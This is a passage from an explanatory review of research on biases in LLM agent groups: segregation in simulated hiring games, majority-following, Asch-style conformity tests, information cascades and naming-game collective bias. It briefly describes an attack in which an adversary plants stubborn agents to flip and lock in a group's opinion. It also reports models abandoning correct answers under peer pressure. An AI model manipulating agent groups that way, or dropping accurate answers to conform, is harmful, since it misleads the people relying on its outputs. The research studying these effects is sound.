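To test whether the models' preferences changed from game to game or stayed the same, as copied ones should, Wu and colleagues used a run-to-run measure, the group assignment stochasticity index:

$$\mathrm{GASI}=\mathbb{E}_g\Big[\mathbb{E}_{r_1,r_2}\big[\mathrm{JSD}(\mathbf{p}_{g,r_1}\,\|\,\mathbf{p}_{g,r_2})\big]\Big]$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon measure, is 0 if a group has the same job distribution in both runs and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. A consultant with a fixed rule, such as Tufas for doctors, would score 0. A consultant that segregated the groups completely but assigned the job classes at random in each game would score 0.75 on average, because a group would get the same class in a quarter of the pairs of runs.

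The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. To see what a copied bias looks like on this measure, Wu and colleagues also ran the game with real ethnic labels (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and jobs that people stereotypically associate with each. The run-to-run scores were much lower:

| Model and prompt | Invented groups | Real ethnic labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 0.56 | 0.14 |
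| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct answer | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The stratification index was between 1.21 and 1.52 with real labels, in the same range as with invented ones. Segregation was therefore similar in both versions of the game, but it came mostly from existing stereotypes when the labels were real and mostly from early results when they were invented.

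Claude Sonnet 4 is the main exception. When it answered directly, it scored 0.30 on the invented groups, as consistent as Gemini was with real ones, so it probably started with a leaning. When it reasoned first, it scored 0.61. o3 scored 0.48, but a model that segregates almost completely should score nearer 0.7 if its assignments are random, so o3 probably repeated some of them. The human figure is close to o3's, but people segregated the groups far less, which leaves less room for differences between runs.

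Wu and colleagues tested for such leanings by giving models a single vacancy with no history, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs. They pooled the 400 choices and computed the stratification index. Claude Sonnet 4 with direct answers scored 0.234, Qwen 0.190, Llama 4 Maverick 0.142, and the rest lower. Random choices should give an index of only about 0.02 in a sample of 400, so by that standard Claude had a clear leaning before the game began, and several other models had a weaker one. Wu and colleagues instead conclude that the models began without associations, because all these scores are below the random baseline of 0.25. But that baseline comes from games of 40 hires, where chance produces much more unevenness than it does in 400 choices.

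The published prompt lists the four groups in the same order every time, so a preference for one group could come from the sound of its name or from its position in the list. Either way, Claude seems to start with a modest preference that decides which group gets the first jobs of a certain kind, and its lack of exploration then turns this into near-complete segregation.

### Why better models did worse

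In all six model families that Wu and colleagues tested, newer or larger models segregated the groups more. The segregation index for Claude Sonnet 4 was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, whose assignments were no more segregated than random ones. According to Tech Brew, the newest models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models again segregated more than their predecessors.

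Standard tests of social bias give the opposite ranking. BBQ, a benchmark that asks separate questions about real social groups, rates the newer models as fairer, but the models with the best BBQ scores did worst in the hiring game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, so they favour a successful group sooner. If so, Haiku looked fair only because it made little use of the feedback. This fits the exploration account better than the idea that larger models absorb more prejudice from text. However, newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides their skill at inference, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that skill.

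Another test measured whether the models could find real differences between groups. Each group was now best at one class of job, with a success rate of 90%, and had rates of 85%, 80% and 75% at the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They named the worst group 23.3% of the time. They did no better with 80 rounds. Wu and colleagues attribute this to early feedback and poor exploration, but the task may have been too hard. Spread evenly, 80 hires give five tries for each combination of group and job class, and a conventional statistical test would need nearly 700 hires from each group to distinguish 90% from 85% reliably. The result is evidence that the models form opinions on very little data, but weaker evidence that a good explorer would have found the right answer.

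### What reduced the segregation

Making the models' answers more random barely helped. Wu and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, to 1.5 for four models. The index fell significantly only for Qwen, and only to 0.91. Asking the models to reason first lowered the index in most cases, but often by too little to rule out chance. The worked example helps explain both results. Random wording helps only if it changes which applicant the model picks, and careful reasoning about a misleading record of early successes can lead to the same choice.

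Lower success rates helped more, as we would also expect from the example. When only 10% of hires succeeded, Llama 4 Maverick's index was 0.31 with reasoning and still 1.23 without it. Only GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored below the random baseline. When Wu and colleagues set each job's success rate to GPT-4o's estimate of a realistic one, which ranged from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o's index rose again to 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

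Extra information about the applicants made the group labels matter less. In the refugee task, adding each person's age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, education by 0.59, and both by 0.70. Adding hair colour lowered it by 0.25, tattoo shape by 0.44, and both by 0.42. None of these traits affected success, so using them did not make the models more accurate. The models could attribute the results to these traits instead of the group labels, and they relied more on the traits that sounded relevant.

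Instructions to be fair, reminders to value equality, and a statement that the city values diversity had mixed effects. By far the most effective change was to the reward. In this version the mayor paid an extra bonus of

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people from the same group whom the consultant had already hired for that class of job. Say a consultant has hired four Tufas for jobs like doctor, all successfully, and no Weki. By the formula in the worked example, it puts the Tufas' success rate at 5/6 and the Wekis' at 1/2. Another Tufa is worth about 0.83 + 0.20 = 1.03 points on average, and a first Weki 0.50 + 1 = 1.50. The Weki is now the better choice even for a consultant that cares only about points.

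With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini scored below the random baseline, and below people who played for the same bonus. A score below random means that the models spread the jobs more evenly than chance would, which they could do by rotating through the groups and ignoring how the hires turned out. So the result shows that the models follow a well-defined incentive, but not that they have become better at exploring. In a game where each group really was suited to one class of job, the same bonus lowered the number of successful hires because it penalised correct choices too.

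A more targeted remedy rewards information instead of evenness. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) treats real recruitment as a bandit problem, in which firms must balance groups with proven records against groups they know little about. Its screening algorithm ranks applicants by their statistical upside potential, so someone from an unfamiliar group can rank highly because the estimate for that group is still uncertain. In tests on recruiting data from a Fortune 500 firm, the algorithm improved the quality of selection. Unlike a permanent diversity bonus, the extra credit for uncertainty shrinks as evidence about a group accumulates, whether or not that evidence favors the group.

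### Ten managers who share their results

In the games so far, each manager learned alone. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (a preprint, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026), Gao and Bai (2025) asked what happens when managers share their results. In each simulated market, ten managers hired from ten groups. In one condition they saw only their own results, and in the other they saw who all ten had hired in the last round and whether each hire had succeeded. The shared information was complete and accurate, and managers remembered everything they saw.

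Gao and Bai ran this with three kinds of manager: Bayesian learners that used Thompson sampling and started from a uniform prior, agents running on GPT-4o, and 2,000 people recruited online. The people earned bonuses for successful hires and saw the groups only as icons of different colours.

When one group was better than the rest, sharing raised earnings by 2.1% for the Bayesian learners, 4.75% for the GPT-4o agents, and 17.01% for the people. The Bayesian learners also found the best group about 170 rounds earlier. When all the groups were equally good, sharing brought no gain, but hiring became concentrated on fewer groups. Gao and Bai measured this concentration by the entropy of all ten managers' combined hires. The last two columns below convert entropy into a number of groups, where a value of 3 means that the hires were as concentrated as if they had been split equally among three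 groups.

| Managers | Rounds | Drop in entropy from sharing | Equivalent number of groups, alone | Equivalent number of groups, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learners | 1,000 | 11.35% | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 58.4% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 50 | 48.5% | 8.5 | 3.0 |

When GPT-4o agents shared results, about 80% of their hires went to a single group. When they learned alone, each group received between 5% and 15% of the hires. When people shared results, one group received more than half of the final-round hires in over 78% of the markets.

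Sharing has this effect partly because all the managers see the same early successes and failures, which depend on luck, and move towards the same favourite. Ten managers who learn alone may each develop a favourite, but their favourites differ, so the market as a whole stays fairly balanced. The measure therefore doesn't separate how much sharing biased each manager from how much it aligned biases that would otherwise have cancelled out. The difference matters less to applicants. A Weki whom one manager overlooks can apply to the other nine, but this is unlikely to help if all ten have come to prefer Tufas.

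The Bayesian learners respond only to outcomes. They don't favor a group because many managers choose it unless the hires succeed, so this effect differs from majority-following without feedback. The human participants did not rely only on outcomes. One wrote that they had watched what others were choosing and "followed their lead", so ordinary copying probably added to the concentration.

Gao and Bai varied the number of managers and groups, the prior, the true success rate and the rule for choosing. One alternative rule usually picks the group with the highest estimate and otherwise picks a group at random. Sharing increased concentration in every variation, but the effect was weaker with more exploratory rules, more optimistic priors and more groups. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the bias shrank when they increased exploration.

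The evidence on who is most biased is weaker. Gao and Bai report that the GPT-4o agents produced the most unequal markets, but people played 50 rounds, the GPT-4o agents 200 and the Bayesian learners 1,000. Favourites need time to form, so comparing the human and GPT-4o markets isn't fair. Game length also affects the gains from sharing. A slow search for the best group wastes a large part of a 50-round game but very little of a 1,000-round one, so the 17% gain for people doesn't mean that they are better at learning from others. The contrast between GPT-4o and the Bayesian learners is harder to attribute to length, because the Bayesian learners played more rounds and remained far less concentrated.

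Because GPT-4o is poor at numerical inference, the software summarised the results for it as beliefs about each group. The experiment therefore mostly tests how GPT-4o chooses when it already has the estimates, and it seems to have stuck closely to the group with the highest estimate.

The hiring game allows a fairer comparison with people because the models and the human participants both played 40 rounds with the same groups and success rates. Each model learned alone, and most still segregated the groups more than people did.

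### Which norm the managers break

When all the groups are equally good, choosing only one doesn't reduce the reward. In the equal markets, the difference in reward between Bayesian learners who shared results and those who didn't was 0.01%, which is indistinguishable from zero. A manager that wants only successful hires therefore makes no mistake by always hiring Tufas. If it were choosing between suppliers of identical paper clips, probably nobody would call its preference a bias.

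It is also hard to find a logical error in a Bayesian learner's reasoning, because its low estimate for the Wekis follows correctly from its prior and its evidence. But the prior is a poor assumption and less neutral than it looks. It treats the groups as unrelated, so 36 successes among the Tufas have no effect on the estimate for the Wekis. A person with some experience of the world would expect groups of applicants to be fairly similar, and would conclude from the Tufas' success that the job is easy. With a uniform prior, the program in the worked example ends up assigning an 88% probability to the Tufas being better than any given group it has never tried.

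The managers break the norm of treating equals equally, because applicants with the same ability have very different chances of a job. They also break a norm of accuracy if they misjudge the groups. A manager that hires Tufas out of habit and reports that it can't judge Wekis is accurate. If it reports that Wekis are worse workers, the report is false, and another agent reading it can't tell that it rests on two or three hires or none. The people in Bai and colleagues' experiments did rate the groups differently afterwards.

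When the groups differ in ability, too little exploration also reduces reward. Suppose a manager that always picks the highest estimate starts with a group whose success rate is 75%, while another group's is 90%. The chance that it never tries another group is 0.75 − 0.25, or 50%. In half of such games, it would make 15 fewer successful hires per 100 than it would by hiring from the better group, and its records wouldn't show the loss.

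### How much the models learned from people

The Bayesian learners developed this bias without human text. For most of the language models, the winners changed between runs, which suggests that they also developed the bias independently. It is still unclear why the models explore so little. Wu and colleagues cite earlier bandit experiments in which language models fixated on the first option that gave a reward, even when this reduced their total reward. A model might have learned this habit from people's accounts of their own snap judgments. The habit could also come from training on problems where a few examples are enough to find the rule, or from the models' difficulty tracking uncertainty over many rounds.

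Both groups of researchers tested finished models, so their results can't separate these possibilities. A natural next step would be to run the hiring game on a pretrained model and its fine-tuned versions, or to swap instruction data as Itzhak and colleagues did. Fitting each model's choices to simple learning rules would also help. If a model's choices matched those of a program that always picks the highest estimate, human text could explain little beyond why the model uses that rule. If the model also matched groups to jobs in ways that its own results don't justify, as the highest scores suggest, it probably started with some expectations about social groups.

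## Following the majority

When Gao and Bai's managers shared their results, a group became popular because its members had succeeded at the job. Agents can also settle on the same choice when nobody learns whether it was a good one. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested this with meaningless options. The final version of their study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026.

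### Agreeing on a letter

All the agents in a group run on the same model. Each starts with one of two opinions, named k and z, assigned at random so that the group begins evenly split. The software then repeats four steps:

1. It picks one agent at random.
2. It shows this agent a list of all the others, under random names, with the opinion that each supports.
3. It asks which opinion the agent wants to support.
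4. It records the answer as the agent's new opinion.

The prompt contains no instruction to agree, no reward, and no hint of what k and z stand for, though it calls the other agents "your friends". The agents have no memory, and the list leaves out the agent's own opinion, so an agent can't repeat an earlier choice just to be consistent. The options need meaningless names because models strongly prefer "yes" to "no". Even with letters, the models slightly preferred one option, so the researchers swapped the two names at random during the game to cancel this out.

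Each model was tested in 20 games with 50 agents, and each agent was updated ten times on average. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in every game, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but didn't reach it before the games ended.

To describe how a group changes, De Marzo and colleagues use the average opinion

$$m=\frac{N_+-N_-}{N}$$

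where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of agents that support the first and second option and $N$ is the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement. They then measured how often an agent picks the first option at each value of $m$. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results fit the curve

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\,[1+\tanh(\beta m)]$$

Here $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and $\beta$ is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent's choice follows the current majority. At $\beta=0$ both options are equally likely. Suppose 35 of 50 agents support the first option and $\beta$ is 2. Then $m$ is (35 − 15)/50 = 0.4, $\tanh(0.8)$ is about 0.66, and the next agent picks the first option with a probability of about 0.83. This is higher than the option's current share of 70%, so the majority tends to grow.

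With a weaker force, the majority would shrink. At $\beta=0.5$, the same majority attracts only 60% of new choices, so the group drifts back towards an even split. The threshold is $\beta=1$, because $\tanh(\beta m)$ is close to $\beta m$ when the majority is small. A small majority that arises by chance therefore grows when $\beta$ is above 1, because new choices favour it more strongly than existing ones do, and fades when $\beta$ is below 1.

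### How large a group can agree

A growing majority doesn't always become unanimous. At $\beta=2$, an agent that sees everyone else agree picks the other option just under 2% of the time. A group of 50 therefore has about one dissenter at any moment, and by chance it will soon have none. A group of 1,000 has about 20, and they will practically never all join the majority at once.

De Marzo and colleagues derive the consensus threshold from the size of such random fluctuations, but a rough count gives the same result. In a nearly unanimous group, the expected number of dissenters is about $Ne^{-2\beta}$, which falls below one when

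$$\beta>\frac{\ln N}{2}$$

For 50 agents, this threshold is about 1.96. Above it, the time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially with size, so a large group never agrees in practice.

For most models, the majority force weakens as the group grows. The critical group size is where this force meets the rising threshold.

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force needed at that size |
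|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 | more than 3.5 |

The researchers tested no group larger than 1,000, so Claude's limit is unknown. Across models, the critical size grew roughly exponentially with scores on the MMLU knowledge test. The researchers compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose because people maintain relationships through years of contact, while these agents read a list of letters.

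There was no right answer in this experiment, so no agent made a mistake. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that following the majority is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". The models are also old by now, the newest being a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024.

The experiment gives little evidence about where the tendency comes from. The curve only means that the odds of picking an option rise by a constant factor with each equal increase in its majority, which is a common pattern in choices between two things. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest, but that doesn't suggest a shared cause. A model that tends to repeat the most frequent letter in its prompt could also produce the curve. This is a real possibility, because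 merely naming an option swayed the models that Yao and colleagues tested. The experiment did include a check that the weaker force in large groups wasn't due to trouble with counting. It didn't include pretrained models, and testing those would show whether fine-tuning matters.

### When the members have preferences

In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of real positions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They added a term $h$ for the model's own leaning:

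$$P(m)=\tfrac12\,\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\}$$

If $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first option 60% of the time. When 90% of the group supports the second option, the agent picks the first only 6% of the time. The group will then stay with the second option for a long time, even though every member leans slightly towards the first.

For some topics, a large enough starting majority kept the simulated groups on the option the model favoured less. Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split, but when 90% started on the other side, nearly every group stayed there. On energy, the same model favoured renewables so strongly that groups ended up choosing them from any starting split. Based on the fitted values of $\beta$ and $h$, an early majority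 could lock in the less favoured option for about 60% of the pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

An attacker could exploit this by adding agents that never change their opinion and then removing them. The researchers write that small numbers of such agents are enough, but in their main example they added 35 to a group of 50. The group kept the new opinion after they removed the 35.

Agents can also have a stake in the outcome. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents earned money only if they all chose the same colour. Each agent then earned £0.20 if that was its assigned colour and £0.15 if it was the other. Agents saw only the choices of their neighbours in a network. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model, reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, while six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160 in total. Some conditions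 differed between the two sets of games, but the gap is just as clear where the conditions match. In one type of network without messages, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 28 of 30 games, and the six open models succeeded in 1 of 180 in total.

More capable models didn't always reach agreement more often. The smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, succeeded in 59 games, while the 72-billion-parameter model succeeded in only 3 because it rarely gave up its assigned colour. This doesn't fit the link between ability and critical group size, although the task differs because each model was assigned a preference.

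Following the majority can also prevent agreement. When Jones and colleagues arranged the agents in nine tight clusters of four and allowed no messages, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 30 games. If one cluster settles on red and the next on blue, nearly every agent sees its own colour around it and has no reason to switch.

### Giving way on questions with a right answer

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched a reference line, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that people who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's were wrong less than 0.7% of the time, while those who faced three actors were wrong 33.3% of the time. A larger majority had no greater effect.

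Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 open models. The nine tasks included a written version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model saw the same wrong answer from seven peers, and on average it switched from its own answer to theirs 13.3% of the time. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, switched 40.8% of the time, while no other model switched more than 16.9% of the time. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the average fell to 6.7%.

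These rates are well below Asch's, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison with people. The effect of an ally shows a clearer difference. Asch's volunteers conformed about 32% of the time against a unanimous group but only 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. In one condition of Soffer and colleagues' test, where the model, the majority and the ally all had the same group label, the models conformed 16.7% of the time without the ally and 16.4% with it. (The labels also changed how much the models conformed, as a later section discusses.) If the models were imitating the people in Asch's experiments, the ally should have reduced conformity. They behaved more as if they were counting how many gave each answer, since seven against one is still a large majority.

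How much a model conforms depends heavily on what it already believes. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents conformed far more on questions whose answers they didn't know, while people conform only slightly more. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, studied this in six of the newest models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model to fill the blank in a sentence 100 times to find out which words it used on its own. They then offered it pairs of words (plus two fillers) and told it that up to ten other participants had all chosen the word in the pair that it used less often.

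| Word chosen by ten others | Average rise in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| A word the model already used in at least 5% of its answers | 49 points |
| An unused word close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| An unused word with partly the same meaning | 24 points |
| An unused word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

In the first row, a single other participant produced a rise of 22 points. The effect kept growing until there were five participants, then barely changed. With ten participants, the rise across the six models ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

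The group may still influence models when they are sure, despite the zero in the last row. If ten other participants always multiplied the odds of choosing a word by ten, a word that the model would otherwise choose 30% of the time would rise to 81%, but one that it would choose 0.1% of the time would rise only to 1%. The same influence could therefore look overwhelming in one case and absent in the other. These sentences also have no single right answer, so switching from "relentless" to another word that fits is not clearly a mistake.

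### When the group could also be right

A test in which the peers are always wrong can't distinguish a gullible agent from one that sensibly listens to others. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a benchmark that also measures how often peers help. A model first answers 3,000 multiple-choice questions alone. It then answers them again in a simulated quiz with three to six peers, whose answers depend on what the model said the first time. The prompt includes four earlier rounds in which the peers always, sometimes or never agreed with the model.

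Song and colleagues define resistance $R$ as the share of initially right answers that stay right, and utility $U$ as the share of initially wrong answers that become right. If a model is right on a share $p$ of the questions alone, its accuracy among peers is

$$A=pR+(1-p)U$$

For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five models, the results depended on both the peers' answer and their record of agreeing with it:

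| Model's first answer | Peers' answer | Right afterwards, if peers had never agreed before | Right afterwards, if peers had always agreed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Right | Most plausible wrong answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Right | Least plausible wrong answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 9.2% | 2.9% |

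A model with the right answer abandoned it between a quarter and a half of the time when its peers contradicted it, and a model with a wrong answer switched to the right one about 70% of the time when its peers had it. Peers with a record of agreement could get a model to replace a right answer with even the least plausible alternative. The newest models, by contrast, almost never adopted a word far in meaning from their favourite. Qwen2.5-14B is a much older model, and it may have been unsure of many of its right answers, since the quiz includes hard mathematics and programming questions.

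Over all the questions, its accuracy fell from about 64% alone to about 58% among peers. Song and colleagues conclude that models are more easily swayed into errors than out of them. But the design of KAIROS accounts for much of this loss, because each peer has only a one-in-three chance of being right, however easy the question. Based on the last column of the table, a model that is right 64% of the time alone would be right about 90% of the time when its peers were right and about 35% when they were wrong. Listening to peers would therefore raise its accuracy as long as they were right a little more than half the time. The design also helps explain why larger models lost more accuracy than the smallest ones, because the larger models were right more often alone but their peers were no more accurate.

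The effect of training depended on the method. Song and colleagues trained the models on similar quizzes with different questions. Averaged over the five models, accuracy among peers was 52.4% before training. It fell to 45.1% when the models learned from sample answers and rose to 59.1% with reinforcement learning. In most versions of the reinforcement learning, the reward depended mainly on a correct final answer. Learning from sample answers also made the models easier to sway, as the average relative loss of accuracy among peers rose from 7.7% to 15.8%. Reinforcement learning left this loss almost unchanged at 7.3%, so its accuracy gain came mostly from the models getting better at the questions. For example, Qwen2.5-14B's resistance to plausible wrong answers from peers who had always agreed with it rose only from 54.0% to 57.7%. These averages come from the appendix and show practically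 no change in robustness to social influence with reinforcement learning, although the abstract states that it made models less robust.

Song and colleagues adapted two prompts from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), an earlier conformity benchmark, but neither made much difference. One told the model to be confident and judge its peers critically, and its accuracy among peers was about 52%, much the same as without the prompt. The other asked the model to reflect on its answer and revise it, and accuracy was about 48%.

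### When it is rational to follow

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conformity. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that people may follow others because they assume the others are more likely to be right, or because they want to gain acceptance and avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. Only the first can be justified as a way to find the truth, and that depends on how good and how independent the others' evidence is.

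Suppose an agent must choose between two answers, A and B, and is 80% sure of B, so its odds for B are 4 to 1. Three peers choose A, and each is right 70% of the time. If they reached their answers independently, each answer multiplies the odds for A by 7/3, and together they multiply them by about 12.7. The chance that B is right falls to 24%, and the agent should switch to A. But if the three peers always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they run on the same model, their answers count as only one opinion. The chance that B is right is then 63%, and the agent should keep its answer.

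By this standard, an agent can also follow the majority too little. In the earlier example with $\beta=2$, a 35 to 15 majority moved the odds to about 5 to 1. If the agents were answering a factual question from independent evidence, this would mean treating each of them as right only 52% of the time. An agent that responds to the share of its peers who give an answer, rather than the number, reasonably allows for the possibility that they may have copied one another, but it will be too cautious if they haven't.

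### Information cascades

Even agents that weigh the evidence correctly can lead one another into error. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this can happen. Suppose agents answer the same question one after another. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each sees the earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

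The first agent follows its private clue and answers A. The second agent's clue also points to A, so it gives the same answer. The third has a clue for B, but it can work out that the first two had clues for A. Two clues outweigh one, so it answers A as well. The third agent would have answered A whatever its clue was, so its answer adds no information, and the fourth agent is in the same position. From then on, every agent answers A regardless of its private clue, which is called an information cascade.

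If an agent goes by its own clue whenever the evidence is balanced, a cascade starts as soon as one answer leads by two. The chance that it starts on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.7^2}\approx 0.16$$

Adding more agents doesn't reduce this risk, because later agents add no new information. If 25 agents each voted based on their own clue, without seeing one another's answers, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. In a cascade, agreement among 25 agents can be no stronger evidence than the first two clues, though an outsider may find it overwhelming.

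Each of these agents makes the best use of what it can see, and none is biased or has learned anything from human text. The failure therefore comes from the order of the answers and from clues that stay hidden. Something similar could happen in software teams, and ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase.

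Language models could do better than the agents in this model, because they can revise their answers later and explain them, which may reveal the clue. They could also do worse. Agents that run on the same language model may misread the evidence in the same way, so even the first two clues may be worth little more than one. A strong tendency to conform makes things worse still. If every agent copied the first answer, the group would be wrong 30% of the time, no better than one agent alone. The Asch-style tests and KAIROS can't measure this risk, because they script the peers and record a single model's answer, so its mistake never reaches another agent.

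Stubborn agents would be less accurate as individuals but more useful to the group. In the example, the third agent is right 70% of the time if it follows its own clue, and about 84% of the time if it sides with the first two when they agree. But when it conforms, later agents lose the information in its clue.

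## Group preferences that single agents do not have

Groups can favour an option that no member favours when tested alone. This is a collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than its members' separate preferences predict. In the experiments on majorities, by contrast, a group settled on an option either by luck or because its members already leaned that way. Most of the evidence for collective bias comes from the naming game, which researchers have used since the 1990s to study how a population can agree on a word without anyone in charge.

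### The naming game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play this game, with every agent in a group running on the same model. At each step, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent then learns what its partner chose, but it remembers only its last five meetings. The software shuffles the list every time so that no letter benefits from coming first.

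The prompt describes a two-player game without mentioning a population. The agents have a reason to match their current partner but none to make the whole group agree, and they never learn which letter is most popular. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every agent saw what all the others had chosen.

Groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama each still settled on a single letter when they had ten to choose from. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

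With the whole alphabet, A always won, which is unsurprising because single agents overwhelmingly prefer it. But in the main experiment, some of the ten letters won much more often than others even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, whose single agents had no significant preference among them. These results come from only 27 runs for Claude and 20 for Llama 2, which is few for ten letters. To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues used a game with only two letters, Q and M, because longer lists create too many possible influences on the outcome to track.

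### How memory creates a preference

An agent with no memories has only its own leaning to go on. After that, its choices depend on what it remembers. Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B responds to different memories:

| What the agent remembers | How often it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| Chose Q, partner chose M | 95.1% |
| Chose M, partner chose Q | 0.5% |
| Both chose Q | 0.3% |
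| Both chose M | 99.0% |
| Failed with Q, then failed with M | 54.9% |
| Failed with M, then failed with Q | 84.8% |
| Matched on Q, then failed with Q | 93.6% |
| Matched on M, then failed with M | 15.9% |

Suppose agent 1 starts with Q and agent 2 with M. They fail to match, and each will almost certainly switch to the other's letter. In their next meetings, agent 1 chooses M but faces a Q, and agent 2 chooses Q but faces an M. Both have now failed twice, and their memories are mirror images. If the model treated the letters alike, the two agents' chances of choosing M would therefore add up to 100%. Instead, agent 1 chooses M 55% of the time and agent 2 chooses it 85% of the time, which adds up to about 140%.

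The same check works for the other mirrored pairs. After a single failure the sum is 96%, a slight leaning towards Q. After a match followed by a failure it is 110%, a leaning towards M. Averaged over the eight most likely histories of two meetings, agents choose M 56.3% of the time in their third meeting. Agents that failed twice account for about four fifths of the excess over 50%.

A preference of this size is enough to start a feedback loop. If 56% of the agents choose M, two random agents both choose M in about 32% of meetings and both choose Q in 19%. Agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just matched, so more agents stick with M than with Q, which makes the next match on M more likely. M won more often than Q in these groups, although chance can still give Q an early lead in a group of 24.

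The evidence that the agents start out neutral is good but not perfect. In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with a true rate between 49.8% and 51.8%. But any initial leaning toward M can hardly be the main cause, because it had disappeared by the second meeting, when the average rate was 48.7%.

"Neutral" therefore describes only the first choice. An agent that chooses M 85% of the time after one pair of failures and Q only 45% of the time after the mirrored pair is already biased. The bias is hard to see because a test of a single agent with no memories never triggers it.

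### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up by the same group and a fourth researcher. It replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, many with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B.

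Running a language model at every meeting would be too slow for large groups. But with two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states, so Flint and colleagues queried the model once for each state and recorded the probability it gave each word. Simulated agents then chose words according to these stored probabilities. In the study's preprint (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), they checked this method by comparing the stored probabilities with live answers for 64 memory states. Four differed significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance.

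They then ran 1,000 games with 24 agents for each model and word pair, and found three patterns:

- **Amplification.** Single agents running on Llama or GPT-4o leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" even more often than this leaning predicted.
- **Creation.** Single agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups running on either model favoured "African".
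- **Reversal.** Single agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups more often settled on "gay".

Amplification is the least surprising, because even a vote among agents that have no contact amplifies a leaning. Counting votes can't explain how neutral agents develop a shared preference or how a group reverses its members' leaning. Neutral agents that vote independently will choose each word equally often, and agents that lean towards "straight" will usually elect it. Reversal is possible because the original leaning fully controls only an agent's first choice. After that, the agent responds to its memories, and these responses can favour the other word.

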